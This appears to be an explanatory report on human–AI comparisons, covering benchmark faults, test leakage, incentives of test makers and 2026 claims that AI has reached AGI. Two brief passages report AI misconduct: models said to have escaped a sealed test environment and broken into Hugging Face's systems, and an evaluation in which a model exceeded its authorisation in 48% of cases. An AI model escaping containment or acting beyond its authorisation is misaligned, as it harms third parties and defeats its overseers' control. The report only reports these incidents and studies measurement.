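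| Audit | What it covered | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 agent benchmarks | 7 with faulty tasks, 7 with faulty grading |
| Tu and colleagues | ScienceAgentBench, 102 tasks | 12 confirmed faults |
| Wang and colleagues | 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks | Major faults in 25.7% of tasks (agentic 20.6%, professional 38.4%) |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 runs marked as failures | 15.3% wrongly marked (OSWorld 17.5%) |
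| OpenAI | 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model often failed | 59.4% of problems |
| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro, 731 public tasks | About 30% of tasks |

These percentages aren't comparable. OpenAI's 59.4% comes from problems that a model had trouble with, which are likely to include more faulty ones. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. When people checked 56 of the major faults that Wang and colleagues' auditor had reported, they fully agreed with 73%. If that rate held for all the major faults it reported, about 19% of the tasks would have one. But the auditor also missed some faults, including 7 of 21 that the maintainers of another benchmark had fixed themselves, so the true share could be higher. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not find undeserved passes.

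Agents can pass faulty tasks. About 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, but the best pass rate reached 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

If people take the same test with the same grader, many of these faults affect both scores. For example, a script that rejects a correct answer from an agent also rejects it from a person. Faulty grading distorts the comparison much more when the human score comes from another study or when the testers assume that people would score 100%.

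### Whether a test measures what it names

A test with no faulty tasks can still measure something other than the ability in its title. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. OSWorld has a similar weakness as a test of using a screen, because agents can do many of its tasks by writing code.

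For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the agent tests described here.

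Newer work suggests that human baselines are still uncommon. *AppSci-Bench* calls them rare in tests of agents. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows Zhu and colleagues' checklist closely and names the lack of a baseline from human researchers as its main gap. The likely reason is that getting a baseline from a team of scientists takes far more time and money than following a checklist.

Developers' reports only partly meet published standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a developer to describe any differences between the human test and the model's, or to explain why there was no human test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models against this standard. The reports included many of the required details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before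 the standard did, so they show what developers did without it.

### Low scores on new tests, high scores on old ones

Published comparisons tend to understate current models because models improve while the research is being done and published. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, from July 2026, lists the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles among people's lasting advantages and gives a best AI score of 4.9%, from a 2025 source. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on those puzzles in October. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a study that used the first figure and took that long to publish would have understated the best result by 57 percentage points.

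Researchers also build new tests where models still fail. Lee describes how Humanity's Last Exam succeeded MMLU, a set of questions on many academic subjects. The top score on MMLU rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting it. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started at 13.4% in early 2025 and reached 44.7% by April 2026. Someone who followed only the newest test would have seen scores drop sharply while the models were improving. A run of low scores on new tests is therefore useful evidence that models still do some things badly, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

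Leakage raises scores on older public tests. Tasks and answers on the open web can end up in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. One problem required a parameter that the instructions never mentioned, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

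OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced fixes or details of the problems from memory. Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem and its solution when given only the task's ID number. These are selected examples, so they show that leakage happened but not how many points it added. Unlike a broken grading script, leakage raises only the models' scores, because the people taking the test haven't seen the answers.

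Keeping tasks private is the obvious remedy. The Remote Labor Index has published only 10 of its 240 projects, while all 480 of the original APEX-Agents tasks are public. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of audits, checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. An independent auditor with access to private tasks could provide most of this without publishing them.

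### What test makers sell

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and concludes that commercial and competitive pressures shape how people build and use benchmarks. For the tests described here, test makers and AI developers can have different incentives. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI sell data to AI developers, so a test that the best models fail helps them advertise more training data. Developers benefit from high scores and can choose which measure to publish. For example, on Agents' Last Exam, Google reported a score with partial credit, while Moonshot's figure matched its model's much lower pass rate.

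A result can be right even when its publisher has a stake in it. OpenAI's first GDPval results put a competitor's model on top, and the company withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after finding faults in the test. But wishful thinking can easily influence choices such as which tasks to drop, and a headline score doesn't show most of those choices. A low score from a data seller or a high one from a developer deserves more checking than a result that goes against its publisher's interests.

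### What a fair comparison would report

- How many people took the test, what experience they had, how the testers recruited and paid them, and whether the human score is an average or the best attempt.
- The time, instructions, tools and AI help that each side had, and what each attempt cost.
- How the testers chose the tasks, and how many they dropped because models passed or failed them.
- Scores for people and models on the same tasks from the same blind grader, with margins of error and the grader's error rate for each side.
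- The model version, harness, number of attempts and date of the test.
- The results of an independent audit and a check for leakage, with a second score that leaves out the faulty or leaked tasks.
- Who paid for the test, and what they sell.

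## Claims that AI is now superhuman in general

In 2026 several senior figures in AI said that machines had matched or overtaken human intelligence. Most used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI as intelligent as people. They seldom specified which people AI had matched or overtaken, or at which tasks.

### Who made the claim, and on what evidence

In July, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, wrote that "superhuman intelligence is here". In an August interview, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he discussed his view that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people have adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago. People would also get used to a system that fell well short of human abilities, so their adaptation could explain why nobody noticed the start of an AGI era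 but isn't evidence that one has started.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses people. Riemer and Peter (2026) reject this in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports an expert's view that the breach shows, at most, exceptional skill at hacking and doesn't prove Altman right.

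OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He was vaguer in a pre-launch interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, treats Brockman's claim as one about history, like dating the start of the smartphone era, rather than a measured result.

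Brockman had been more specific in the spring. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes his prediction that AGI would still be "jagged" but would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Testers could check whether AI meets this high minimum standard, but it doesn't require AI to be better than people at those tasks.

OpenAI supported the launch with benchmark scores, including its ARC-AGI-3 result and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI also told customers they could delegate work with more confidence in Astra's judgement. As evidence, it gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they exceeded their authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on an older model, but OpenAI reported no human comparison. An agent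 that stays within its authorisation can also still make other mistakes, such as quoting last year's prices.

"AGI has arrived," Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on 6 September, crediting Astra. He had already agreed in March that AI had reached AGI, but by the podcaster Lex Fridman's unusual test of whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition. TechSpot reports that on a later earnings call Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which is a narrower claim than general ability.

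Huang also has a financial stake in the answer. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips used to train Astra, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. He could still be right, but his post gave readers no definition or test to check his claim against.

### What "superhuman in general" could mean

The range of things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that those early models already counted as AGI. Someone can accept that and still think people do most things better.

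*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and tests models with methods that psychologists use on people. A model could meet this standard by matching such an adult in all ten abilities, without being better at anything.

The least demanding version of the superhuman claim is that AI outscores the average person when results are averaged across tasks. Testing it requires a representative sample of people and an agreed list of tasks with weights, and the weights can decide the result. Suppose a model scores 95% on written problems and 50% on visual ones, while the average person scores 60% and 80%. With equal weights, the model leads 72.5% to 70%. If visual problems count for 60% of the total, it trails 68% to 72%.

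OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, defining AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test that, someone would first have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and whether physical work counts. The test would then have to cover whole jobs, including their missing information and delayed consequences, and compare the systems with people who do those jobs for a living. The systems would also have to be autonomous, so nobody could correct their work during the test. GDPval can't settle the question because its tasks are digital and come with the context needed to do them.

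In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects that the definition contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. It can also change over time. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will account for a smaller share of spending, and AI's success at it will count for less. Using the wages of a fixed year would solve that problem, but it wouldn't answer Johnson's objection that care and ethical judgement count for little.

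A much stronger claim is that AI is better than the relevant specialist in every field. Proving this would require comparisons with specialists in each field, but a single field where specialists are clearly ahead is enough to disprove it. The card game *Slay the Spire* was one such field in October, when top players still did far better than the best model at the hardest difficulty. Excluding card games because they aren't professions would mean the claim no longer covers every field.

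Speed and cost can also make AI superior without making its work better. The relevant measure is the cost of a result someone can use, including the checking and any work a person has to redo. On DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of its attempts, at about $7 each, compared with about $680 for a professional's time. If checking takes the same share of that time as it did in GDPval (about 27%), it costs about $183. Having the agent try first, and a professional redo the failures, would then cost:

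$7 + $183 + 0.753 × $680 = $702

That is slightly more than it costs to give the whole job to the professional, even though the agent's attempt costs only about 1% as much. At a 50% pass rate, the total would fall to $530, a saving of 22%. The real saving may be larger, because DAYJOB's pass mark is strict and a professional could probably reuse parts of the failed work. Where checking is quick, as with a form or a simple chart, AI can already be far cheaper.

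### The case for the claim

Mathematics provides the best evidence of superhuman ability. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5 to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem about when polynomial maps can be reversed. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal model and used Astra to formalise and verify it.

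These results avoid many of the problems with benchmarks. The models could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had them. The human comparison is unusually demanding, since specialists had worked on both problems for decades without a 30-minute limit or a flat fee. A mathematician might still have solved either problem next year, and people chose which problems to give the models. But solving a problem that the whole profession had failed to solve is hard to describe as anything less than superhuman performance on that problem.

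Proponents also point to AI's breadth. A person who could solve a major problem in fluid dynamics probably couldn't also lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and answer questions in most of the world's languages. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that we shouldn't require machines to master everything when no person does. People's abilities are uneven too. The finance students in GAUGE scored below Claude Fable 5 on average, and an excellent analyst may be very bad at writing software.

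Chen and colleagues are more cautious than the executives. Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes their three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert problem-solving in several fields, and, at the superhuman level, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Early in 2026 they credited language models with the first two levels but not the third. The mathematical results since then arguably meet the third, but only in one subject. The few people who have made such breakthroughs weren't better than everyone else at everything, so a breakthrough is a sign of exceptional ability in one field but little evidence of it in others.

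Public tests also lag behind the models that companies have built. OpenAI describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as more capable than Astra, so Astra's scores probably understate what OpenAI could do in September. But OpenAI's description doesn't show that the unreleased model is better at running a shop or choosing between job applicants. A claim about AI as a whole can draw on several models, but the AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with another system's abilities, since a company can delegate work only to the model it has.

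There is also some evidence of better judgement. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to show models how the company does things, but that these instructions now made Astra's work worse because it found better approaches by itself. If that holds outside OpenAI, newer models may need much less guidance about unstated conventions. He gave no figures, and the users he described were OpenAI's own staff, who also develop the model.

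### The critics and the replies

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked Astra's results against tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. Astra also had no results on some of the proposed tests, including the imitation game, for which the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested, so the comparison leaves the claim unproven but does not refute it.

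Some proposed tests require a body. In the coffee test, for example, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Chen and colleagues respond that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. That is a fair point about intelligence, but it doesn't show that AI meets OpenAI's definition, because a great deal of paid work is physical.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, given how badly models do on simple questions about pictures. Such failures refute the claim Walsh was disputing, that AI has every human ability. They have little bearing on whether AI does better than people on average, unless they are common in the tasks that count.

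Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra a genuine advance but expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world work. He notes that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Both would take success on eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, replies that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

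That reply works if the question is whether AI has reached an ordinary person's level, because an ordinary person would fail those tasks too. It is a much weaker defence of the claim that AI is superhuman, because very hard tasks are a fair test of that. The consultants don't make that claim. By their definition, which requires learning, collaboration and building tools, AGI has arrived but is only just competent.

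Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, from independent researchers who warn that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation may explain part of some scores, but not the proofs, because no prompt can make a false proof correct. It also doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because most of the gain from the better harness came from letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning.

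In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to inferring general intelligence from task performance at all. Writing before the autumn's results, they argued that AI's proofs mainly recombined existing techniques and that some of the open problems were obscure rather than deep. The charge of obscurity does not apply to Navier–Stokes, which is a famous problem. Their broader objection still stands, because even a brilliant proof is little guide to how well AI would do work in which goals shift and evidence is incomplete.

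They also cite a 2025 study directly relevant to contextual judgement, in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, whereas models tended to give a confident one. A test that scored only the final ratings would have missed this difference. Newer models may be more careful.

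The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further, arguing in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because an enormous table of stored answers could in principle give the right replies without being intelligent. This is a serious objection to some definitions of AGI, but it matters less for claims about performance, since a table that diagnosed patients better than doctors would still be better at diagnosis. How a system works does matter for predicting its performance on tasks nobody has tried.

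Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. They are right about finished skills, but an employee who has to learn a new firm's habits from a few examples needs to learn efficiently. ARC Prize includes that efficiency in its definition of AGI.

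### Two faulty inferences

An AI system that can solve problems that defeated every mathematician may still be no better than people at easier tasks. In mid-September, when AI was already solving famous open problems, the best model still misread a third of the clocks in ClockBench. Success at hard problems is often a better guide to a person's other abilities, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and someone who could settle Navier–Stokes could almost certainly read a clock.

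Models do transfer some skill between fields. Agüera y Arcas argues that learning to predict text, unlike learning chess, requires so much knowledge of the world that it prepares a model for an unlimited range of tasks. This explains why models can attempt almost anything, but it doesn't explain why they should be better than specialists at all of it. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a program can check a proof quickly, and METR found models much weaker on tasks without such feedback. A superhuman proof is therefore weak evidence of how well the same system would handle an ambiguous request from a client.

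The opposite mistake is to conclude from a model's failures that it isn't superhuman at anything. Few people would doubt a mathematician's proof because its author lost at cards. Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who respond to each AI success by predicting that AI will fail at something slightly harder. If a model solves an important problem that a sceptic said AI would never solve, its inability to count objects in a picture is no reason to dismiss the solution.

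An agent's failures limit what we can claim about its general ability. Proving theorems doesn't make an agent safe to leave in charge of patients if it approves the wrong discharge from a clinic. But a mathematician can use an agent's proofs even if the agent misreads clocks.
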